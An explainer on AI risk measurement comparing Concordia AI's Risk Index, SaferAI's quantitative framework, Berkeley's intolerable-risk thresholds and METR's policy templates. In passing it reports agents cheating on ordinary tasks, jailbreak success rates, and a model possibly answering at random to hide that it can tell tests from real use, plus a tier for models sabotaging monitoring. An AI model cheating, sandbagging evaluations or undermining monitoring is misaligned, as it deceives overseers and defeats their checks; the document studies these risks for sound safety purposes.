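A simplified example, with illustrative weights, Safety Score and formula, shows how an index of this kind behaves. Suppose one model held all three record cyber scores in the first report: 88.0 for knowledge, 91.7 for exploiting flaws and 40.0 on CyBench. With equal weights, its Capability Score would be (88.0 + 91.7 + 40.0)/3, or 73.2. Suppose also that its Safety Score was 60 out of 100, and that the index is the Capability Score multiplied by the fraction by which the Safety Score falls short of 100. The index would be 73.2 × (1 − 0.60), or 29.3. If the developer raised the Safety Score to 80, the index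 would halve to 14.6, although the model would be just as good at hacking.

Concordia AI also identifies the riskiest models without combining their capability and safety scores. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose there are three models: X scores 70 for capability and 40 for safety, Y scores 60 and 50, and Z scores 80 and 60. Y is not on the frontier because X is more capable and less safe. Z is on it because X, though less safe, is also less capable. This method gives no overall ranking, but it doesn't require deciding how much safety makes up for a given level of capability.

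### The first report: new highs in all four domains

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index had risen by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biological risks, 17 percent in chemical risks and 50 percent in loss of control.

These figures describe the worst model so far because Concordia AI used a cumulative maximum, which can never fall. If four models released in turn had indices of 20, 30, 25 and 22, the cumulative maximum would rise from 20 to 30 and stay there, even though the last two models were safer than the second. This is a reasonable measure of what an attacker can get hold of, since an attacker can choose the worst model available, but it is a poor measure of whether developers in general are becoming more careful.

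Trends differed considerably between developers. The GPT and Claude families kept low indices in every domain. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. A large rise in the highest index could therefore come from one or two model families.

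Other trackers support the favourable result for Claude. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the center's own risk index. In September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) graded nine developers, with higher scores for lower risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second. The agreement suggests that their good results don't depend on one organisation's formula, although trackers that rely on similar public tests could share the same mistakes.

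#### Rising ability in cyber offence and biology

The cyber results are the clearest evidence of growing ability. In one year, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 for knowledge of attacks, from 55.4 to 91.7 for exploiting flaws, and from 25.0 to 40.0 on CyBench. The average of these three best scores rose by 47 percent, noticeably more than the highest cyber index did, possibly because some of the most capable models also had strong safeguards, which would have lowered their indices.

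The best model's CyBench score of 40.0 is equivalent to 16 of the 40 tasks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab had set the yellow line in its framework at more than 40 percent, so if the two organisations ran the test in the same way, the model was one task short of crossing it. The best model in the laboratory's own tests had solved ten tasks. Differences in the number of attempts or the time allowed could account for part of that gap, but the comparison shows how quickly a "green" result can go out of date.

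In biology, four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at finding problems in laboratory procedures. Two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, beat the experts on cloning experiments. The experts still did better on DNA and protein sequences, scoring 79, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5.

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. These results are better evidence than a multiple-choice score, but they do not show that a novice with the model could complete the work. In cyber offence, AISI found that in 2023 models could complete only tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, but by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks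 that usually require more than ten years.

Progress in chemistry was slower. Scores for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly and varied little between models, which fits the small rise in the highest chemical index.

#### Safeguards that had not kept up

Refusal rates for dangerous requests varied enormously between models.

| Test | Models with high refusal rates | Models with low refusal rates |
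|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | 40% refused over 80% of requests | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio (biology) | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem (chemistry) | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |

Of the two biology tests, 40 percent of models refused more than four in five requests on SciKnowEval, but only 15 percent did on SOSBench-Bio. A model's Safety Score for biology therefore depends partly on how much weight Concordia AI gives each test.

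Jailbreak resistance was also uneven. On StrongReject, 40 percent of models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout.

Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, and they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. In the simplified formula above, a model with 50 percent more capability and the same Safety Score has a 50 percent higher index. Risk can therefore grow when safeguards do not improve along with capability, even if no developer weakens them. The AI-45° Law warns against this kind of imbalance, and the platform measures it more directly than the Shanghai framework's zones do.

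Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia AI concluded that most models fell short, a stricter and more sensible standard than Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line of 40 on the same test.

### Early 2026: better refusals, but no progress on loss of control

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. The improvement is encouraging because weak refusals were among the worst results in the first report.

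The difference between the two trends is not very surprising. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons can collect dangerous requests, train the model to refuse them and check whether it does. Listing every situation in which a model might mislead its users is much harder, and training a model to look honest in tests may not make it honest elsewhere.

Loss of control is also harder to measure, and trackers measure it in very different ways. Concordia AI uses honesty as a proxy and early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* includes forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival,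 and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it.

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It might deny any interest in power, for example, but still cheat at a programming task because cheating was the easiest way to finish. The cheating test probably comes closest to how people use agents, since it records what a model does rather than what it says about itself, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Stagnation in Concordia AI's measure is a reason for concern, and the case would be stronger if tests of this kind showed the same pattern.

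### Version 2.0 and the severalfold rise

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not specify the threshold or the models, and the importance of the news depends on both.

The threshold could plausibly be one of the Shanghai framework's yellow or red lines, because version 2.0 of the framework came out in the same month as the new platform. But it could also be the performance of human experts, which several models had already exceeded on some biology tests in 2025. Exceeding expert performance would be a reason to investigate further, but would not by itself justify stopping a release.

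The size of the rise also calls for caution. The highest indices rose by 17 to 50 percent in the year before the first report, so a severalfold increase by the following summer would be a sharp break with that trend.

An increase this large would be hard to reach on the 2025 cyber tests through greater capability alone. The hypothetical model that held all three records had a Capability Score of 73.2, and a perfect score of 100 would be only 37 percent higher. Under the simplified formula, any further increase would have to come from weaker safeguards, but Concordia AI had just reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. If the new version introduced different tests or a different formula, that change could easily account for much of the jump, at least in cyber offence.

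The rise would still be meaningful. Suppose an old model scores 90 on an easy test and a new one scores 99, which is a tenth higher. On a harder test the same two models might score 10 and 40, which is four times as high. The harder test shows the difference more clearly because almost every model gets nearly full marks on the easy one. Replacing the tests may have been right, since scores of 88.0 and 91.7 already left little room for improvement in 2025.

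An index can also rise severalfold from a very low starting point. Under the simplified formula, a model with a Capability Score of 70 and a Safety Score of 90 has an index of 7. If its Safety Score falls to 70, its index triples to 21. That is a real decline in safety, but the index is still lower than that of an equally capable model with a Safety Score of 60.

As with the changes to PACEbench, scoring the same models under both methods would separate these explanations. If a model from 2025 had an index of 20 under the old method and 50 under the new one, the change in method alone would account for a 2.5-fold increase. A new model with an index of 100 under the new method would then be twice as risky as the 2025 model, not five times. Concordia AI could make this comparison more easily than Shanghai AI Lab could in February 2026, because its monitoring platform already has a record of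 older models' scores.

### How the choice of formula changes the ranking

Any single index depends on decisions about how to weigh ability against safeguards. The invented example below has two models, and a higher index means more risk.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Score | 80 | 40 |
| Safety Score | 75 | 40 |
| Index if capability is multiplied by missing safety | 20 | 24 |
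| Index if capability and missing safety are averaged | 52.5 | 50 |
| Multiplied index after someone removes all safeguards | 80 | 40 |

Multiplication makes B the riskier model, while averaging makes A slightly riskier. If both models have open weights and an attacker removes their safeguards, A is twice as risky as B. None of these answers is wrong. Multiplication suits a service whose strong safeguards hold, and the comparison without safeguards suits an open-weight model used by a skilled attacker.

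Multiplying the two scores avoids one fault of the averages that Shanghai AI Lab used for biology and chemistry in 2025, because a model with no dangerous knowledge gets an index of zero even if it never refuses a request. But a model that has all the dangerous knowledge and refuses every request also gets zero. Publishing both scores next to the index mostly solves this problem, because readers can then tell the two cases apart.

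Averaging across attacks involves a similar choice. If a StrongReject score is a simple average over the 31 jailbreaks, a model could block 25 of them completely, fail completely against the other six and still score 81. A determined attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so the worst result is a better guide to that risk than the average, though the average is a fair guide to how the model handles casual misuse. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* lets users switch between average and worst-case scores and change the weight given to capability. Such a setting would be simple to add to any risk index and would show which rankings depend on the formula.

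The number of attempts matters for jailbreaks, as it does for hacking tests, because a model that looks very safe against a single attempt may not be safe against repeated ones. Gray Swan reports that one attempt at a chemical weapons jailbreak had a 5.7 percent chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25 percent chance against GPT-6.2 Astra.

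### Public tests and public access

Concordia AI's tests are mostly public benchmarks, which makes its work easier to repeat and check. But the questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. A high Capability Score could therefore overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, and a high Safety Score could reflect training on the same dangerous requests. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but outsiders then can't inspect them and have to trust that they are good. A monitor could use both public and private questions and check whether a model does much better on the public ones.

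Public benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them do well. In the September 2026 dashboard, five of nine developers got an A+ for refusing direct requests for chemical or biological harm, but their overall grades for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks ranged from A- to B-.

Testing closed models through the interfaces that developers sell to customers measures the whole service, including any filters around the model, and the developer can change that service at any time. This method also cannot test models that a company uses only internally. By contrast, METR tested the most capable internal models at four companies and saw non-public information about their use, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Few outside organisations get such access, whereas Concordia AI does not need a company's permission to test a product that is on sale. Its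 platform is therefore better suited to comparing many developers than to finding out how dangerous the most advanced model is.

A monitor can test open-weight models much more thoroughly, because it can download and alter the weights. Concordia AI's first report found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally similar in capability and safety, apart from lower scores for open-weight models in biology, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary. But models with the same Safety Score can differ in how well they are protected. Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

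They conclude that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, and that developers should say so when they report them. A single index does not show that uncertainty. Concordia AI could instead publish two figures for each open-weight model, one for the model as released and one for the model after its testers have tried to remove the safeguards. If the second figure were much higher, the first would mainly describe the risk from people who use the model as released.

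## SaferAI's framework: thresholds derived from a stated tolerance for risk

Concordia AI's Risk Index can show that one model is riskier than another, but not whether either is too risky to release. Judging that requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, and at what probability. SaferAI's framework, published in February 2025, starts with this decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

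Campos and colleagues argued that AI companies had written their safety policies with little reference to what other industries had learned over decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* made a similar argument a year later. Campos and colleagues were most concerned that the companies had not defined a risk tolerance. Without a fixed limit, risk can rise gradually with each new model.

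The framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

### Identifying risks

A developer begins with published lists of AI risks. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must document the reason. Testers inside and outside the company then look for unlisted risks. For example, a model that can read very long documents might help with a biological weapon by using papers the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. An analysis of only the model's own knowledge would miss this risk.

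For the most serious risks, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its causes. E-T-C analysis in the Shanghai framework has a similar purpose, but Campos and colleagues also want a probability for each step.

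### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

Campos and colleagues prefer to express a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a harmful scenario and quantify only its probability. Their example is a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be very lax as a real limit, since it allows a 65 percent chance of at least one such event in ten years.

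SaferAI thinks regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI had no equivalent, so for now SaferAI wants developers to consult the public, then set and document their own tolerance. A company could choose a lenient figure, but outsiders could at least see it and object. At present, SaferAI argues, each company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance that few outsiders can work out.

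The developer then uses its risk models to turn the tolerance into thresholds for key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous the model is, and key control indicators, which measure how well the mitigations work. A risk indicator might be the model's score on a hacking test, and a control indicator might be the share of jailbreak attempts that fail. Once a model reaches a risk threshold, its mitigations must reach the corresponding control threshold. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they can. This is stricter than the Shanghai framework's red zone, where a developer may suspend deployment without pausing development.

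The risk tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that few mitigations exist for the most severe risks. A developer may therefore have to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit the model's capabilities.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than $100 million a year in expected losses from ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment. Analysts estimate that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and that each successful attack costs $10 million. They divide the attack into three steps and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did.

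| | Without the model | With the model's full help |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the hospital's network | 20% | 30% |
| Spreading to the main servers | 25% | 50% |
| Locking the files before anyone notices | 40% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 60 |
| Expected losses per year | $200 million | $600 million |

The right-hand column describes a model that solves 12 of 20 tasks on a hacking test. The score is the key risk indicator, and 12 is its threshold. Without safeguards, the model would add $400 million a year in risk, four times the tolerance.

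Safeguards reduce the added loss by denying some attackers the model's help. Let *a* be the share of attempts that still get help, *N* the number of attempts, *p₀* and *p₁* the chances of success without and with the model, *D* the damage per attack and *T* the tolerance. The developer stays within the tolerance if

*a* × *N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *D* ≤ *T*

With these numbers, *a* × 1,000 × 0.04 × $10 million must not exceed $100 million, so *a* can be at most 0.25. The threshold for the key control indicator is therefore that the safeguards deny help in at least 75 percent of attempts. The developer could check this by hiring testers as skilled as the criminals and counting how many fail to get useful help.

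Suppose the testers find that the safeguards stop only half of the attempts. The developer could improve the safeguards or train a less capable model. With half of the attempts getting help, the chance of a successful attack with the model's help could be at most 4 percent instead of 6. Otherwise, the regulator would have to raise the tolerance to $200 million to satisfy the formula.

A real developer would have to consider many scenarios together. Campos and colleagues compare the overall risk tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among the scenarios. A company that wants its model to excel at programming might accept more risk from cyberattacks and therefore less from other dangers.

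### Mitigation and governance

Risk treatment covers three kinds of mitigation, each with its own control indicators. Containment measures protect the weights from theft and keep an AI agent from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks, limit what users can do. Assurance processes are meant to provide positive evidence that a model will not cause harm even though it could. Campos and colleagues think such evidence will become necessary once models are so capable that tests can no longer show they are harmless, but they acknowledged in early 2025 that no process could yet give strong assurance for large language models. Without such a process, their rule, applied strictly, would stop development once models became that capable.

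Under SaferAI's framework, developers do most of this work before the main training run. They can forecast roughly how capable a model will be from its size and the computing power used to train it. Starting early gives them time to build strong security, and they face less commercial pressure to cut corners when the release date is further away. During training and after release, developers keep measuring both kinds of indicator. They also watch for outside changes, such as criminals using language models more, that would make the original estimates too low.

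Campos and colleagues recommend that a named senior manager be responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but does not make the risk decisions, and a board committee and independent auditors check the whole process. This separation matters because a small change to an estimate can decide whether a model passes, and a manager with a release date to meet should not be the only person to approve such a change. In the hospital example, lowering the chance of spreading to the main servers from 50 to 35 percent would cut the added loss from $400 million to $220 million.

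### The Berkeley thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes some thresholds that a developer can compare directly with test results, without first calculating the probability of harm. The researchers see value in such calculations but doubt that these can give a clear limit for rare disasters. In one example they cite, analysts estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other experts disputed the assumptions behind both figures. Raman and colleagues therefore aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and prefer to err on the side of caution.

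Their proposals cover eight categories of risk, including discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption, which most company policies leave out. The most precise figures are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model poses an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- raises an attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
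- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar rating of an attack plan by at least 25 points out of 100
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, provided that the gain is at least 10 points

If novices score 20 on a test and experts score 60, for example, the third threshold is 40. Raman and colleagues chose the halfway point to leave a margin of safety before novices reach expert level. They also suggest that developers consider the upper end of the uncertainty range. If a trial found a gain of 18 points but the true gain could plausibly be between 8 and 28, the developer would need a larger trial before calling the model safe.

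These rules are much easier to apply than SaferAI's, but a limit in percentage points can miss a large increase in risk from a low starting point. Suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1 to 20 percent. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from one every 20 years to ten a year, but the 19.9-point increase would be below the first threshold. SaferAI's method would capture the increase in risk because it multiplies the chance of success by the number of attempts and the damage.

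The two proposals also treat safeguards differently. Raman and colleagues want some thresholds set without regard to safeguards, because attackers can so often get around them. In the formula above, this means setting *a* to 1. That is sensible for open-weight models, but it treats a developer's well-protected service as if it had no safeguards.

Raman and colleagues are less confident about their threshold for deception. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell testing from real use at least 60 percent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe. Guessing would give 50 percent. They recommend that a developer stop scaling up a model that reaches the threshold, since its other test results may no longer be reliable. A low score is weak evidence of safety because, as they point out, a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random and stay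 at 50 percent.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Campos and colleagues admitted that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given level of mitigation keeps risk below a tolerance. SaferAI has since tried to develop better ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method in which analysts choose scenarios, divide each into measurable parts and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each part, and combine the answers.

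SaferAI published the first large application in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The risk indicators are scores on CyBench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

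Experts had to estimate most of the link between test scores and harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models have to rely on expert judgment because there are so few precedents. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone could require 50 estimates from each person, each with a range of uncertainty. They discussed their answers as a group and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

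In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these results probably understate how much it now helps attackers.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which can lower an average artificially. Suppose an attack without AI has a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $21 million, for an average of $3 million. An estimate of around $1.5 million with AI that leaves out the rare disaster would halve the average while raising the typical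 cost. At least part of the apparent fall therefore probably comes from a flaw in the method.

Both the nine human experts and the simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios depend on the simulated experts, which were compared directly with humans only in this scenario.

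The test scores are also uncertain. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 55 percent of CyBench tasks. Concordia AI's first report also covered that model, but the highest CyBench score in the report was 40. Only Anthropic's figure would cross Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line.

The nine models also cover only half of SaferAI's mechanism. They link risk indicators to harm but do not calculate how good the safeguards must be, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues say that analysts could account for safeguards by multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which is the role of *a* in the hospital example. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. The figures are more useful for comparisons, such as identifying the step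 of an attack that AI makes easiest.

### Two approaches to risk modelling

In September 2026, researchers from SaferAI, Berkeley and several other organisations reviewed progress in the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), compares SaferAI's scenarios with an approach that Jackson and others had developed at Berkeley. Its authors include people who developed each approach, and they do not say which is better.

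SaferAI models specific attacks from start to finish and adds up the expected harm. The Berkeley approach models the wider system, including defences, to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. For example, the chance that an attack succeeds might depend on the attacker's skill, the AI's ability and the quality of the victim's defences. When new evidence arrives about one variable, analysts can update the rest. (SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, so the main difference is in what the models represent.)

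The Berkeley approach better represents how attack and defence affect each other, but it needs many estimates. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to a new attack and attackers adapting in turn. SaferAI's scenarios are easier to connect to a particular safeguard, but each covers only a small part of the possible attacks.

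This limited coverage is a serious problem for SaferAI's framework. The workshop's experts suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk because they omit unmodelled scenarios. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds the tolerance, but not that it stays within it. If the modelled scenarios total $90 million against a tolerance of $100 million, one overlooked scenario could put the total over the limit. Jackson and colleagues conclude that setting thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper estimates, while rougher figures can be enough for choosing between mitigations.

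Dependence between steps is another source of error. If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, both succeed 25 percent of the time. If the same poorly defended networks are vulnerable at both steps, the figure could be as high as 50 percent. SaferAI asks its experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which should help but is hard to do by intuition. Adding more detail does not necessarily solve the problem. Many participants doubted that the available data could support complex models, whose precise results might give a false impression of accuracy.

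The participants largely agreed that the field should use several models, as climate scientists do, instead of looking for a single best one. Two models might produce different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much damage each would prevent. A developer could then act on that ranking with some confidence, even without a reliable estimate of the total damage.

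### Whether guessed probabilities are better than none

The main objection to this method is that the probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them compounds the errors. In the hospital example, suppose the analysts' three estimates for an attacker with the model's help were each too low by a third, and the true chances were 45, 75 and 60 percent. The whole attack would succeed about 20 percent of the time instead of 6, and the safeguards would have to stop about 95 percent of attempts instead of 75. No one has the data to tell which figures are right. Analysts can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but they have no such records for AI risk models because the catastrophes those models describe have not happened.

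Supporters of quantification reply that unstated guesses are worse. A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable whether or not it writes down a number. Murray and colleagues, in their account of the method, argue that nobody can show a company was wrong to say that its model does not "significantly" increase the risk, whereas people can compare a forecast that damage will rise tenfold with what happens. Published estimates also let critics identify the step they disagree with.

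The nuclear industry offers some support for this reply. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, risk calculations forced nuclear plant operators to write down assumptions they had left implicit. The calculations also allowed the US regulator to set a limit of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Experts disputed the early estimates, but the work still produced useful findings.

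Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI model can fail or be misused in ways nobody has anticipated. Checking forecasts against events also works much better for common harms than for rare ones. A few years of data could refute a forecast that ransomware losses will rise tenfold, but ten years without an AI-assisted pandemic would provide almost no evidence of whether the yearly chance of one was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

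The reply therefore makes a convincing case against vague language, but a less convincing one for letting a calculated probability decide whether to release a model. The Berkeley thresholds show that a rule can be explicit without such a probability, although choosing 25 points is also a judgement about how much risk to accept. Until the estimates improve, a developer could use simple, cautious limits to decide when to stop and risk models to decide which safeguards to build first.

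Researchers can also test parts of a risk model without waiting for a disaster. In the hospital example, they could measure the second step by running an uplift experiment on a practice network. If the success rate rose from 25 to 40 percent, the analysts could replace their guess of 50 percent with that measurement. Jackson and colleagues recommend more such trials. They also favour having outside evaluators challenge developers' risk models, and warn that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it.

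These questions already have legal consequences. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modelling without prescribing particular practices. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as state of the art. California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no numerical limit on its probability.

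## METR's policy templates and its 2026 Frontier Risk Report

A company that must publish a framework under California's SB 53, or that has signed the European code of practice, can start from one of METR's sample frameworks. The most complete one is in the public domain, so anyone can copy it, fill in the blanks and publish the result. METR can therefore influence what companies promise by making some promises easier to write than others, although it has no power over their models.

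### From a comparison of policies to a sample text

The templates build on *Common Elements*, METR's comparison of company policies, which covered twelve policies by its March 2025 edition. It compares them on nine elements, including the thresholds, safeguards and conditions for halting described earlier, as well as security for model weights, a testing schedule and a procedure for updating the policy.

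In the December 2025 edition, six of the twelve policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's lacked only conditions for halting development, while Cohere's had four elements. These counts measure which subjects a policy covers, not how firm its commitments are. Under accountability, for instance, METR quotes both Anthropic's commitment to an outside review of its compliance about once a year and Google DeepMind's aim of telling governments about certain dangerous models.

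The December edition also prints passages from the European code and SB 53 next to the companies' own words, so a company can check its draft against both the law and its competitors' policies. But a text based on common practice mostly reflects what companies were already willing to promise, and METR has acknowledged this limitation more openly with each revision of its sample.

### The sample framework and its revisions

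METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy for an imaginary frontier developer. METR based the April 2025 version on the third draft of the European code, then rewrote it in August to follow the finished code. It revised the text again on 18 November and published a comparison of the August and November versions.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal sources | European code | European code, with SB 53 added |
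| Origin of each passage | Not marked | A key separates European rules, Californian rules and METR's own additions |
| Risks from internal use | No separate section on reporting | A section on internal-use risk reports |
| Record of changes | No separate section | A changelog |
| METR's disclaimer | Not necessarily METR's view of an ideal framework | Not state of the art, and not enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels |

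The most striking change is a disclaimer METR added in November, which says the sample does not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". A company could therefore adopt the sample word for word and still have a framework that METR considers inadequate. The key helps developers see why each passage is there, but it also shows which passages they could delete without breaking a rule.

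Under the November text, a developer starts assessing risks when the main training run begins and does quick checks each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) doubles. It repeats these checks before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. The most capable models on the market get a full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions, such as for a model that hasn't changed since its last report.

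The August version contains METR's proposed risk tiers, or capability thresholds. METR warns that the safeguards attached to them may not be enough.

| Risk | A model reaches the tier if it can | One of the required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours | Identity checks for users who want advanced hacking help |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help non-experts who are trying to cause more than 100 deaths | No public release of the weights |
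| Automated AI research | Complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than double researchers' speed | A written case for safety, approved by a board and an outside organisation before internal use |
| Sabotage | Undermine its developer's security, safety research or monitoring | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning before internal use |

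METR left the harmful manipulation tier blank, with a note that the developer should define a measurable one. That is a large gap to leave to a company, given how much trouble Shanghai AI Lab had distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

The eight-hour tiers soon became outdated. By November 2025, METR was building longer tasks because frontier models could complete many of its existing ones, most of which took people eight hours or less. By spring 2026, it found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. A developer that had copied the August tier for AI research would probably have needed a new one within a year.

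Another rule in the sample requires strong protection of the weights only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This threshold can rise by itself as open-weight models improve, because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one.

### A lighter template for developers behind the frontier

Full testing for dangerous abilities is expensive, and a small developer may have no model that could plausibly have them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers such developers a cheaper first stage. The developer presumes that a model poses no catastrophic risk if it passes three checks:

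- It scores below set levels on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which shows that it is behind the frontier of early 2024.
- It scores below set levels on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these checks, the developer must test it more intensively and begin matching its safeguards to the results. The developer must try as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as an attacker with the weights would, including by training the model on harmful tasks. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous abilities the developer can rule out. For any that remain, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment. It repeats the process every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the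 effective compute of the last one tested.

METR leaves the levels blank but supplies scores for comparison. For ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in biology laboratory procedures, they are:

| Who took the test | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 79 |
| o1-preview | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 |

The template calls for a threshold significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, so a developer might choose 50 percent. A model that scored 46 percent would then pass, while one that scored 53 percent would trigger the full process despite scoring well below an expert. The wide margin is sensible because an inexpensive test only roughly indicates what a model could help someone do.

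The developer also has to score its model in the same way as the two reference models, which got 32 tries at each question and were graded only on their most common answer. If a model picks the right answer half the time and splits its other picks equally between two wrong ones, its most common answer over 32 tries would be right about nine times in ten. A developer that gave its own model only one try per question could therefore badly underestimate it.

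#### How the levels go out of date

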